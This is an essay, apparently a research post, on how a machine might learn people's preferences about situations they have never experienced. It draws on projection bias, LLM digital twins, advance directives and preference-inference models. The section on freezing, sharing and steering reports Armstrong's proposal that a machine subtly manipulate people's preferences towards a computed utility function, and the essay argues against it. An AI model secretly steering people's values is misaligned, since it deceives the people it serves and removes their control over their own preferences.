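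Some psychologists also argue that part of the error comes from asking two different questions. Suppose a researcher asks X how unhappy bankruptcy would make them, then asks a year after the bankruptcy how happy they are in general. X may have been right that the bankruptcy would upset them whenever they thought about it, but spend most of the day thinking about other things. The forecast would then look wrong even though X had answered the question correctly.

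Loewenstein and colleagues answer doubts about the scales with experiments on short-term changes such as hunger, in which people choose a snack, so the result doesn't depend on how they interpret a number between 0 and 1. These experiments are a good reason to believe that people underestimate changes in their tastes, but they can't be used to work out how much of the difference between 0.39 and 0.56 comes from this underestimation and how much from the way people answered.

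For a value-learning method, the larger problem is that these studies measure how people feel rather than what they would choose. If a patient rates life on dialysis at 0.56, we still don't know whether they would give up a year of life for a new kidney or rather spend their money on a holiday. The result about adaptation is probably the most useful one here, because a machine could add a sentence to its question asking X to consider what they would get used to in poverty. This keeps the question short, but it also nudges X towards a particular answer, so the method would need independent evidence that people do get used to the thing in question. The sentence would do harm in a question about noise, for instance, because people tend not to get used to it.

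Habits may also affect whether X would save. Loewenstein and colleagues analyse a model in which people become accustomed to whatever standard of living they have. Projection bias leads them to spend too much when they are young, because they don't fully appreciate that they will come to need more to be equally satisfied. As they get used to spending more, they may decide to spend more than they had planned and so save less than they intended. This result comes from a model rather than from observing savers, but it suggests that "I would save" is an especially unreliable forecast. It also suggests that someone used to being rich might feel a more urgent desire to spend than someone with the same small income who had never had a larger one. If so, a machine that predicted X's preferences from those of poor people in general would underestimate how much a newly poor X wanted to spend.

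### Imagining vampires and aliens

Distant situations in Armstrong's sense can be stranger than illness. L. A. Paul, whose work on transformative experience raises doubts about how well anyone can foresee such changes, has also studied how people answer questions about them. In *Modal Prospection*, Paul, McCoy and Ullman propose that people use a "self simulator". The idea comes from research on how we predict the motion of falling and colliding objects, which some cognitive scientists think we do by running a quick, approximate simulation in our heads, like the physics software in a computer game. We may predict other people in a similar way, by working out what they would probably do given what we think they believe and want. Paul and colleagues suggest that we predict ourselves this way too.

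On this account, a self-forecast is a prediction from a person's *beliefs* about their own values, and it need not involve the mental processes that would make the decision in the real situation. Those beliefs can be wrong, and people are often unaware of what influences their choices. In a 1977 experiment, people chose among four stockings that were in fact identical. They were more likely to choose the ones they looked at later, but they didn't mention the order in any of the eighty reasons they gave.

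The philosopher Alvin Goldman offers a rival account, in which people imagine themselves in the situation and use their own decision-making processes to predict what they would choose. This could make self-forecasts more accurate if people start from the right mental state. But a rich X would still have to start with the preferences of a poor X, which are what X is trying to find out. Paul and colleagues think it is too early to decide between the two accounts.

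They also think that people in new situations often imagine how they would respond first and discover their preference afterwards. For example, someone imagines an offer, notices that they would refuse it, and concludes that they care about their family more than they had thought. This fits Armstrong's view that a one-step hypothetical partly reveals a preference and partly creates one.

Paul and colleagues surveyed 500 American adults, recruited through an online work platform, and 365 philosophers, from graduate students to faculty. Each person considered ten far-fetched offers that would change their life in some major way. In one, friendly aliens invite you to travel the universe with them, but you can never return to Earth or contact anyone there again. In another, you can use a magical hourglass to freeze everybody else in time, but you have to decide in advance for how long. Others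 involved becoming a vampire and consulting an all-knowing oracle. People said yes about four times out of ten.

Among those who refused an offer, the median confidence in their answer was 96 out of 100 for the online workers and 80 for the philosophers. Those who accepted were somewhat less confident. Yet about 75% of the online workers and 53% of the philosophers said they had learned something about themselves from the survey. It's hard to see how so many people could have been so certain of their preferences and still had something to learn. Paul and colleagues suggest that the confidence may come after the answer, because a person who has just said no sees themselves as the kind of person who says no. A learner therefore shouldn't assume that a confident self-forecast is accurate, or give a preference a large weight because X sounds sure of it.

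People's answers were weakly related to their present lives. Happier people accepted fewer of the offers, with a correlation of −0.26 for the online workers and −0.16 for the philosophers. People with more children also accepted fewer (−0.24 and −0.13). This could be a form of projection bias, if unhappy people assume that they would stay unhappy on Earth. It could just as well be good sense, since a parent does lose more by leaving with the aliens.

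Nobody can check these forecasts, because no aliens have come. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that people might not do what they say they would do. Someone who likes to think of themselves as adventurous may enjoy accepting an imaginary invitation, which commits them to nothing, but might stay at home if a real spaceship were waiting. X has a similar motive to say that they would save, because they are proud of being thrifty and can say it without having to sit in a cold flat.

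This difference between imagined and real choices could be even larger for moral questions, where people have more reason to want to think well of themselves. Researchers can measure it by putting some people in the real situation and only describing it to others. They can do this for situations like owning a mug or facing a minor moral dilemma, but they can't make people rich or poor at random.

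Paul and colleagues compare someone facing a momentous, unfamiliar decision to a castaway who has to build a boat out of cardboard. The castaway's rough sense of how objects behave probably won't keep the boat afloat, but it may be the best guide available. The comparison is fair for a person deciding alone, but a machine might have other sources of information.

### Asking somebody else

The machine could ask X's friends. The mug experiment is discouraging, since the owners and buyers were predicting each other and missed by almost half the difference between their valuations. Each group seems to have started from what the mug was worth to them. If X's friends are also rich, they would presumably start from their own taste for saving, and the machine would get the same bias from a dozen people. Their agreement would make the forecast look more reliable than it was. A friend who had once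 been poor would be much more useful, though they might not share X's temperament.

When a patient can't communicate, doctors often rely on a relative to predict which treatment the patient would choose. Researchers can test a relative's accuracy by describing an imaginary illness to the patient and the relative separately, and seeing whether the relative picks the same treatment as the patient. This is a sensible test if the aim is to respect what the patient says now, but a poor test of whether the relative can foresee the judgement the patient would make once actually ill.

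Suppose a healthy woman says that she would refuse dialysis because life on it would be unbearable. Her husband predicts that she will say this, and scores a point. Her sister has nursed a dialysis patient and predicts that she would accept the treatment, which counts as an error. If the woman falls ill and is glad to have the dialysis, the sister was right about the judgement and the husband was right only about the forecast. (Whether the woman's earlier refusal should bind her doctors is another matter.)

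Some bioethicists have proposed replacing or assisting relatives with a language model trained on the patient's writings and records. Such a model might predict a woman's opinions better than her husband does. But most people do most of their writing while they are well. A model trained only on that writing will be better at predicting what she would say about dialysis while healthy, but not what she would say once she is on it.

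### Language models that imitate a person

Researchers call a language model a *digital twin* when it is given detailed information about one person and answers questions as that person would. A good twin would be convenient for value learning, because a machine could ask it thousands of one-step hypothetical questions without bothering or influencing the real X.

Reports of how accurate these twins are can differ widely because there are two ways to calculate a correlation. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate three things from 0 to 10, and a twin gives the average answer for both of them.

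| | Ann | Ben | Twin of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free holiday | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| A tax rise | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A toothache | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For both Ann and Ben, the correlation between the person's three answers and their twin's is about 0.98. But the twins' answers don't show which of the two people gave the higher rating on any question. The twins' answers reflect only that people in general like holidays and dislike toothache, and nothing specific to Ann or Ben.

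*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses the second method, and notes that an earlier study with a much higher correlation had used the first. By the stricter measure, twins with detailed information about their human counterparts did better than models with less. A model with an empty description of the person had a correlation of 0.080, and random answers had 0.001. But the twins' correlation with their humans was modest, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. The detailed information also made the twins better at reproducing people's exact answers, so they did learn something about the individuals, though much less than the word "twin" implies.

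The first kind of correlation has some value. A machine that didn't account for people's hatred of toothache would be dangerous, and much of what X wants in poverty will be what anybody wants. But a predictor based only on what people generally want can't show whether X is unusual, and the rich X and the poor X disagree about a trait that varies a lot from one person to another.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds the same weakness when models use a person's writing to predict their scores on the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality traits. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the models' built-in expectations of how people score. This can produce a low average error because most people are near the middle. If eight people score 3 on a five-point scale, one scores 1 and one scores 5, a model that predicts 3 every time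 is off by only 0.4 on average, but it is off by 2 points for each of the two people for whom a personal prediction would have been useful.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* also checks the predictions for people with unusually low or high scores. The clearest signs that a model was predicting the individual appeared in only a few combinations of model and trait, and the most convincing came from GPT-4. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may well do better. Researchers will still need to look at unusual people separately, because a model can also lower its average error by predicting the average person better.

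*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests for this problem by subtracting the human's answer from the twin's to get an error, then fitting a line to see how the error varies with the human's answer. If a twin gives everybody the same answer, the error falls by 1 point for every point the human's answer rises, so the slope is −1. If the twin's errors are unrelated to the human's answer, the slope is 0. A slope in between indicates that the twin is pulling people's answers towards the middle.

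The human participants in that study completed 17 tasks in a fourth round of data collection, of which 16 were classic experiments on biases in judgement and one was about pricing. They had already done the same tasks in earlier rounds. Repeating the tasks shows how consistent each person is, which matters because we can't expect a twin to match somebody's answers much better than that person matches their own earlier answers. But it also means that the tasks were not new to the participants.

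None of these tests compares a twin's answer with the judgement of somebody whose circumstances have since changed drastically. People answer personality questionnaires about the life they already have. A researcher can hide some of the answers from the model, which makes those questions new to the model but does not put the person in a new situation.

Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't be enough, because a perfect twin of the rich X would reproduce X's projection bias. Asked about poverty, it would answer, as the rich X would, that it would save. A machine that consulted it would get +1 when the right answer was −4.

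To predict the in-situation judgement, a machine needs data of the kind that the transplant study collected, from the same people before and after a change. With forecasts and outcomes from enough people who had become poor, it could estimate $a$ for poverty and correct X's forecast. It could also combine the correction with what those people turned out to want. Suppose X's corrected forecast is −4 with a standard error of 2, and the experience of similar people suggests −2 with a standard error of 1. Statisticians would normally weight each estimate by one over the square of its error, if the errors are independent, which gives

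$$\frac{0.25 \times (-4) + 1 \times (-2)}{0.25 + 1} = -2.4.$$

The other people get more weight here because the correction has doubled the noise in X's own answer. A language model could help decide which people are similar to X, which seems more promising than having it answer in X's place.

No such data exist for a world of uploaded minds. The machine could still ask people about uploading when they were tired or rested, ill or well, and measure how much their answers changed. This would reveal only the part of projection bias that varies with their state. Everyone who answers has always had a body, so if having one distorts all their forecasts in the same way, comparing the forecasts won't reveal the distortion.

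## When an earlier preference binds a person who has changed

Suppose a rich X learns that a poor X would want to spend the money, but still wants it saved and asks the machine to lock the account. Later X loses everything else, needs the money for heating and can't get at it. Armstrong worries about outcomes like this, in which somebody rails against a past self's preferences, which still constrain them. The lock gives the rich X authority over the poor X instead of just counting both their wishes, and we need a better reason for that than how strongly the rich X feels.

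People sometimes claim the authority to bind their later selves in ordinary life. Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He can't reverse the decision if he opts in. Fernando likes the idea now, but knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew relates this to an older, more dramatic case about a landowner.

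### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that she should regard a husband without them as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

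Most of us think that a person of sound mind can release others from any promise made to him. Parfit compares this with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. By this standard the wife is free to revoke the document, because her husband's judgement is unclouded and he has only changed his mind.

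Parfit thinks the wife could still believe herself bound if she thinks she made her promise to someone other than her present husband. In his theory, a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, and the psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, can weaken. After enough change, we may speak of a later self. The wife loves the young man she married and may feel that he has gone. Her promise is then like one she made to a friend, now dead, to look after his children, because nobody can release her from it.

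Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that this reasoning also undermines the document. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away his land, because Parfit accepts that it isn't obvious that one self can bind another by a promise. The wife has aged too, and if twenty years are enough to replace her husband, they have probably replaced her with someone who never promised anything. Beck allows that the changes may be only partial. In that case she keeps some of her obligation and her husband keeps some of his power to release her from it, and Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether these cancel out.

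This is a serious problem for X's lock. If the rich X and the poor X are the same person, the poor X can cancel the instruction, as the general can. If they are different people, the rich X has no right to lock up the poor X's money. X can avoid the problem by giving the savings to the children today. The Russian couldn't do this with his land because he had not yet inherited it. After the gift, a poor X would have nothing to unlock, and X would have bound nobody. But X would also lose the use of the money while rich, which is a fair test of how much X wants the children to have it.

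Pettigrew thinks the influence an earlier preference should have is a matter of degree. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self decides for the collective until a successor takes over. The present self must give some weight to the values of the future selves its decisions affect, though it may give its own values a bit more. It may also owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit it. The young Russian sacrificed nothing to acquire the estates, but X's savings exist because X went without things for years, so a poor X may owe the rich X some consideration. However, giving a past self some weight doesn't mean letting it overrule the present one, and Pettigrew admits that his view doesn't fix how much weight each self should get. Fernando's pledge at least leaves nine tenths of the pension to the later self who will live on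 it.

### Ulysses contracts

Parfit contrasts the Russian with somebody who asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. The friend can justify refusing without any theory of successive selves, because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit says the same of Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang.

In psychiatry, a *Ulysses contract* is an agreement in which someone with a recurring illness asks, while well, for treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. Imagine a woman who has had three episodes of mania, and each time gave away her savings and was appalled afterwards. She asks her doctor to admit her to hospital when the next episode starts, even if she insists then that she has never felt better.

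Her request has two advantages over X's lock. She has been manic before, so she knows what she is asking for, whereas X has never been poor. She will also recover and can then tell her doctor whether to do the same next time, while X may never be rich again.

The doctor might still treat her refusal as proof that she is ill. If she decides during a good month that she no longer wants the contract, saying so could get her admitted. The contract should therefore name some other sign of an episode, such as several nights without sleep. Any machine that enforces an earlier wish also needs some other sign, because X's disagreement with the rich X is not by itself evidence that X's judgement has failed.

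### The contented patient

A harder case involves Margo, a real woman with dementia. She read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names, but Firlik, who knew her, thought her one of the happiest people he had met. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented. In his version, she now needs such treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

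Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already given the main argument for following such a directive. It runs roughly as follows.

1. We respect people's choices because this lets them shape their lives by their own values, and not merely because they know their own interests best.
2. A person has this right only while they have a general capacity to direct their life by a coherent set of values.
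3. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so their present wishes have no claim on us as exercises of autonomy.
4. A decision made with the capacity stays in force until the person revokes it with the capacity.
5. The demented patient is the same person as the one who signed.

It follows that we should carry out the directive even if it contradicts what the patient now wants.

Dworkin's argument depends heavily on its first premise. On the rival view, which he calls *evidentiary*, we respect people's choices because they are usually the best judges of their own interests. He concedes that this view would give a directive very little authority, since people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. But he thinks the view is wrong, because we also let people act against what they believe to be their interests. We let people smoke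 even when they wish they didn't, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it. Dworkin bases the directive's authority on the person's wish, when they write it, about the shape of their whole life, so it can keep that authority even if they misjudged what would be good for them later.

Dworkin supports the fourth premise with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he begs, Dworkin would give him the blood. If an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion on recovering his senses, Dworkin would withhold it. Dworkin concludes that the difference lies in the man's capacity to overrule his earlier decision, not in his predicted regret, because he would also give blood to a competent man who was certain to regret it the next day.

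Not everyone will share this judgement about the deranged Witness, who dies while begging to live. Even those who do may hesitate over Margo. If the Witness were treated and recovered, he would regret the treatment, which would confirm that he had never changed his mind. Margo will not recover, so she will never regret being treated.

Dworkin also argues from Margo's interests. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains his distinction between *experiential* and *critical* interests. Experiential interests are in things we value for the pleasure of having them, such as a casual game of golf, and people who don't enjoy golf are not making a mistake. Critical interests are in things whose absence makes a life genuinely worse, and Dworkin generally ranks them higher. Margo's pleasure in her days is an experiential interest, while her wish about how her life should end is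 a critical one. On this ranking, following the directive is better for her as well as more respectful.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser rejects the conclusion, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She has two main reasons. The first, as *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* reports it, is that Margo did not know how good her life with dementia would be, so acting on her uninformed preference would not respect her autonomy. The second, from *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), is that we have duties to protect people living with disabilities, and Margo is now one of them, even if she was not when she signed the directive.

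*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* answers the premise about knowledge by noting that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that setting all of these aside would be paternalistic. This is true, but most people who choose in ignorance can change course when they learn more. On Dworkin's view, Margo had already lost the standing to change anything by the time she found out what dementia was like for her.

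Whether her ignorance matters depends on why she signed the directive. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, her forecast was wrong, and the directive loses its force, as a preference for a Swedish skiing holiday does when there is no snow. If she thought, "Even if I am happy, I don't want my life to end like that", she had already allowed for being content, so her contentment gives no reason to think she would have signed anything different. Doctors often can't tell which she meant. One extra sentence in the directive could settle this, and without it the case for letting a happy woman die seems weak.

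Other critics attack Dworkin's account of what patients have lost. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes the claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they lack the capacity for autonomy. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to have their present choices respected, because having them respected gives them a "sense of liberty". Jaworska's challenge is more damaging, because if Margo still *cares* about something, and doesn't merely enjoy it, then her present wishes rank equally with her earlier one on Dworkin's account, and the directive no longer automatically overrides them.

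### When a lock is justified

Binding a person to an earlier preference is easier to defend if they foresaw the change, if their later judgement is impaired, and if the arrangement can be revoked.

| | Foresight | Impairment | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Russian | He expected his ideals to fade | None | Only through a wife who has promised to refuse |
| The woman with mania | She has seen it happen three times | During an episode | By her, once she is well |
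| Margo | Of the dementia, but perhaps not of the contentment | Serious, though critics dispute how much she has lost | On Dworkin's view, by nobody |
| X's locked account | None, until X accepts the corrected forecast | Doubtful | Depends on the lock |

X's foresight is the easiest of these to improve. A machine can refuse to lock the account until it has told X that a poor X would probably want the money, and asked whether X still wants the lock. This doesn't give X the right to bind a poor X, but it at least ensures that X knows the lock would probably overrule a poor X's wishes. Without the warning, X might expect to be grateful for the lock and not think of it as overruling anyone.

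Impairment is more contentious, because the earlier self usually wants to decide what counts as impairment. Dworkin suggests that a demented patient's choices may show a loss of capacity if they break radically with the values of the patient's earlier life. Used alone, this test would also imply that the Russian has lost capacity, although he is sane. Poverty could impair X's judgement for a few bad weeks, but that wouldn't mean that every later wish to spend resulted from impairment.

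A waiting period would protect X's savings from a moment of panic but still let X act on a settled change of mind. For example, the bank could open the account if X asks twice, a month apart. The Russian would have found this useless, since a settled change of mind was what he feared, but he was claiming much more than X needs to. The wait could also leave X in an unheated flat for a month. An exception for emergencies would help, if X agrees beforehand on what counts as one.

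Waiting doesn't help in Margo's case, because nobody can reconsider if she dies for lack of treatment. If doctors treat this infection, they can still decide not to treat the next one. This favours treating her when it's unclear why she signed. But the policy isn't neutral, because each treatment prolongs the sort of life she may have signed to avoid, and that can't be undone.

### Being told what you want

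X's lock was self-imposed, but in Armstrong's agenda, the limits on a person may come from a utility function that a machine has assembled from millions of their partial preferences. He expects that when the machine tells people "this is what you really prefer", they will almost inevitably answer "no!". They may not mind the result itself, but they object to having it imposed on them. Armstrong classes this as a *gratification*, a preference about how something comes about, such as wanting to win a game by a clever move instead of just winning.

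Armstrong's earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes the problem under the heading "You're not the boss of me!" Suppose the synthesis announces the values $R$, and write $c(R)$ for the values the person claims to have on hearing this. The person accepts the announcement only if

$$c(R) = R.$$

For a thoroughly contrary person, $c(R)$ differs from $R$ whatever $R$ is. If they are told they are a saver, they will claim to be a spender, and vice versa. No announcement can satisfy them, and improving the machine's accuracy won't help.

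This resembles a self-referential preference, such as "reject whatever any synthesis says I want". The synthesis takes the person's preferences as input, but this preference is about the output. Armstrong normally avoids such loops by ordering meta-preferences and letting each refer only to those below it. A preference about the final result can't have a place in that order, because the result depends on everything in it. He thinks purely logical paradoxes of this kind can probably be solved, and he worries more about the ordinary human version.

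*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* offers a partial answer. If the person would object equally to every result, the machine can ignore the objection. Suppose two plans for X's money are worth 20 and 18 to X before any objection. If X resents both by 5, they are worth 15 and 13, and the first is still better. If the objections differ, the machine has to weigh them against the value of each plan. X might resent the first plan by 5 because the machine presented it as a verdict, and the second by only 1 because X helped to draft it. The first is then worth 15 and the second 17, so the machine should choose the second.

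People can also reject the result without being contrary. In another example from the post, a machine expects that a person will come to give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and so uses the average:

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5.$$

The person will end up at either 0 or 10, and will disagree with the machine in both cases. If the person also wants to agree with the machine, that gives it an incentive to push them towards 5.

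X may also be right to say no. If the machine inferred X's wishes about poverty from bank statements from when X was rich, X is right to protest, and dismissing the protest as wounded pride would discard good evidence. One way to check, with X's permission, would be to show X several plans without saying where each came from. If X likes a plan until learning that the machine wrote it, X is objecting to the source, but if X dislikes the plan unlabelled, the synthesis probably contains a mistake.

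### Freezing, sharing and steering

Armstrong suggests a person might agree to freeze their preferences, partly under the machine's guidance. If the rich X's preferences stayed fixed, a poor X would still want to save and would have no reason to complain about their past self. Armstrong thinks human preferences are likely to become stable before long anyway, and that it is better to choose the preferences people end up with than to let them drift.

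The agreement to freeze is an earlier preference that binds a later self, and it binds more tightly than the Russian's document did. He could at least ask his wife to revoke the document, but a right to revoke a successful freeze would be nearly worthless, because the frozen person would not want to use it. Freezing also prevents the changes that come from learning. A commenter on Armstrong's *A theory of human values* objected that his scheme would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to settle philosophical questions, and that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That might produce better values on the day of the freeze, but it doesn't answer the objection to locking them in. He acknowledges elsewhere that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are, and that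 it is hard to leave room for it once values have stabilised.

Armstrong also reports Tim Genewein's suggestion that the person could help construct the utility function, with the machine producing a first version and refining it with them. Since Armstrong thinks we construct the function rather than discover it, the details can vary somewhat, and people tend to resent a decision less if they helped make it. They may also catch errors. The drawback is that this takes many conversations, and one-step hypotheticals were kept short because long exchanges let a machine shape the answers.

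Armstrong's most controversial suggestion builds on that one. He writes that if we are confident that the utility function is "pretty safe", we might want the machine to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. Asked why, he explained that our preferences are inconsistent, and that people who are told their true preferences will probably insist on slightly different ones because they don't want a machine telling them what they want.

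The commenter who had asked proposed letting people have these moments and change the function if they think they want to. They might learn over time that being capricious with their AI doesn't serve them well. But if they discovered that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel even more and trust it less.

Armstrong's position has some merit. He is talking about small differences between two versions of someone's values, and only after other checks have gone well. The commenter's alternative also relies on people learning from their mistakes, which works for a holiday budget but not for a decision that nobody can undo.

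But the risk of discovery adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret steering saves 4 points of resentment if it stays secret and costs 15 if it comes out. It is worthwhile only if the probability $p$ of discovery satisfies

$$4(1-p) > 15p,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 21%. With a 2% chance of discovery each year, the total chance passes that level in the twelfth year. If the machine did this to millions of people, one leak would alert all of them.

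This argument would not work against a machine that was certain never to be caught, even though such a machine would be more frightening. A better objection is that most people strongly prefer not to be secretly manipulated, and a faithful synthesis of their preferences has to include that one. Armstrong expects people's other preferences to stop the machine from forcibly changing them so that they want what it has computed. It's hard to see why those preferences would permit the same change if it were made gently. Steering would also spoil the evidence that the function was safe, because if X objects to the function, is steered, and then approves of it, we learn only that the steering worked.

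None of this counts against steering that a person knows about and has asked for. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he were a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. He is sure that his preferences will drift towards hers if he spends more time with her. A machine could help him by suggesting that he call her. Giang would know what the suggestion was for, and he could ignore it if he changed his mind.

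## Preferences that rest on a mistaken picture of the situation

X's wish for an accountant is a mistaken-model preference, and Armstrong is right not to act on it as it stands, because X would drop it on learning that a poor X has no accountant. But a machine that deleted X's statement would lose evidence that X wants competent advice about money and expects to follow it. A poor X could get such advice free from a debt charity. If the machine can either book an appointment there or give X another £50, X's statement may be the best reason to book the appointment.

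### Repairing the preference instead of deleting it

Armstrong's agenda gives three ways to repair such a preference. One is to keep the goal behind it. In his example, someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. If they are wrong about that, the synthesis should keep their preferences for happiness and respect, and the machine should steer them away from the relationship.

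The machine first has to find out how much of the preference depends on the mistake. Suppose the person wants the relationship with a strength of 8 (the numbers are invented), with 4 coming from the happiness they expect, 3 from the respect and 1 from fondness. Correcting the error lowers their preference for this relationship by 7, but they still want to be happy and respected, and are still fond of the other person. Asking "Would you want to be with them if it made you no happier and nobody was impressed?" might reveal the fondness. But the answer may be unreliable, because people often don't know why they want things, as the stockings experiment showed.

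Armstrong also suggests restating a mistaken preference as a conditional. If someone opposes felling trees because they believe trees can think, the synthesis can keep "if trees could think, it would be wrong to fell them". This doesn't protect any actual trees, but it preserves the person's concern for things that think, which would matter if someone engineered a thinking plant. X's wish becomes "if I have an accountant when I am poor, I want their advice", which would apply if X's accountant offered to work for free.

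The conditional is the more cautious repair because it attributes nothing to X that X didn't say, but it is useless in most cases of poverty. "X wants competent advice" does apply there, but it involves a guess, since X may have valued the accountant's discretion or simply liked having an accountant. A synthesis can keep both versions and put more confidence in the conditional.

The remaining repair deals with satisfaction that would fade as the person got used to having what they wanted, which psychologists call the *hedonic treadmill*. Suppose X expects a bigger house to bring 5 points of enjoyment a year for ten years, or 50 in total. If the enjoyment really halves every year, the total is only

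$$5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots \approx 10.$$

If the longer hours X must work to pay for the house cost 20 points, the correction reverses the decision.

This repair should affect only the part of a preference that depends on the satisfaction. A person can want to finish writing a novel while knowing that the pleasure will be gone in a week. The machine also needs evidence that the particular satisfaction would fade, since people don't get used to everything.

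Armstrong's repairs remove a person's factual errors but not their bad character, so if the person is selfish or bigoted, the synthesis will be too. Factual error and bad character can be hard to tell apart, for example when a bigot cites a false crime statistic. If correcting the statistic leaves the hostility unchanged, the statistic probably wasn't the reason for it.

### Inferring a goal from a choice made in error

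X mentions the accountant, but more often a machine would have only a person's actions from which to infer both what they believed and what they wanted.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that does this. They describe a person by a utility function, a set of beliefs about the state of the world, and some further quantities for impatience and random error. The person chooses an action $a$ with probability

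$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}[a]},$$

where $\mathrm{EU}[a]$ is the action's expected utility *according to the person's own beliefs*, and a larger $\alpha$ means fewer random errors. The learner begins with a prior over every combination of beliefs, utilities and the other quantities. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations that make the observed actions likely.

The main example of a false belief is a walk to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The walker takes a long route past the noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at the cafe. They may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or they may have avoided the shorter route because it passes a donut store that would have tempted them. If they thought the noodle shop was open, the route is good evidence that they like noodles.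 If they knew it was closed, we learn nothing from the route about whether they like noodles, because they would have walked the same way in either case. A learner that infers preferences from the route keeps track of these combinations of belief and taste instead of settling on a single taste.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same behaviour in their own words. Forty people saw the walk past the noodle shop, and 31 others saw a walk that ended at the more distant donut store. For both walks, the learner's three most likely explanations matched people's. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple tastes ranked above those involving temptation.

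This result shows that the learner interprets behaviour roughly as people do. It can't show that either interpretation is correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no real taste for noodles to check against. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human opinion. Armstrong might be less troubled, since he thinks our habits of interpreting one another give us an assumption we can't get from behaviour.

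Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more practical worry that this approach depends on what researchers currently know about human error. If researchers leave an important bias out of the model, the learner would have to attribute its effects to something else, possibly to what the person wants.

### When a false belief and an unusual goal predict the same choice

Even a learner with a complete list of errors can't always tell a mistaken belief from a stronger desire, because expected utility multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. Someone who thinks an outcome is ten times as likely as it really is can behave exactly like someone who wants it ten times as much.

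Suppose X, who is poor, pays £2 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £1,000. The ticket pays out £1 on average, so buying it looks like a mistake. Here are two possible explanations for why X buys it.

| | Chance of winning, as X sees it | Value of the prize to X | Value of the ticket to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X misjudges the odds | 1 in 100 | £1,000 | £10 |
| X needs the full £1,000 to pay off a violent lender | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £10 |

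Both explanations make X equally likely to buy the ticket, so watching X buy one every week wouldn't help to tell them apart. This is a small-scale case of the 2018 impossibility result. But the machine should explain the odds in one case and deal with the lender in the other.

The machine can find out which explanation is right by telling X the true odds. If X had misjudged them and believes the machine, the ticket's value to X falls to £1 and X stops buying. If X is frightened of the lender, the information changes nothing. So to find out whether a preference rests on an error, a machine often has to correct the error first, or at least predict how the person would react to the correction.

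### Starting from goals the learner already knows

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, resolve the ambiguity by starting with tasks whose goals they know. If we know where a driver is trying to go, we can infer what the driver believes about the roads from the wrong turns. Assuming those beliefs stay the same, we can then work out where the driver is going on other days.

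The beliefs in their model are about what each action does. Let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability, in the person's own view, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. To this person, the action is worth

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from the new state, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. On the known tasks the learner has $R$ and fits $T$ to the person's actions. On a new task it has $T$ and fits $R$.

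One known task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the buttons. If the person has only tried to reach one target, the learner can explain anything they do by supposing they think every button leads straight to it. With several targets, the same belief about each button must explain the person's behaviour towards all of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares. The users had the controls mixed up, so one might press "left" and move down. A standard algorithm, which assumed that the users understood the controls, failed to infer their goals. An algorithm that first inferred the users' mistaken beliefs about the controls could then infer their goals accurately. Another, which estimated beliefs and goals together, did better than chance but much worse than the one that learned the beliefs first. The researchers could check these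 results, unlike those of the noodle shop experiment, because they had chosen the users' goals and mistakes themselves.

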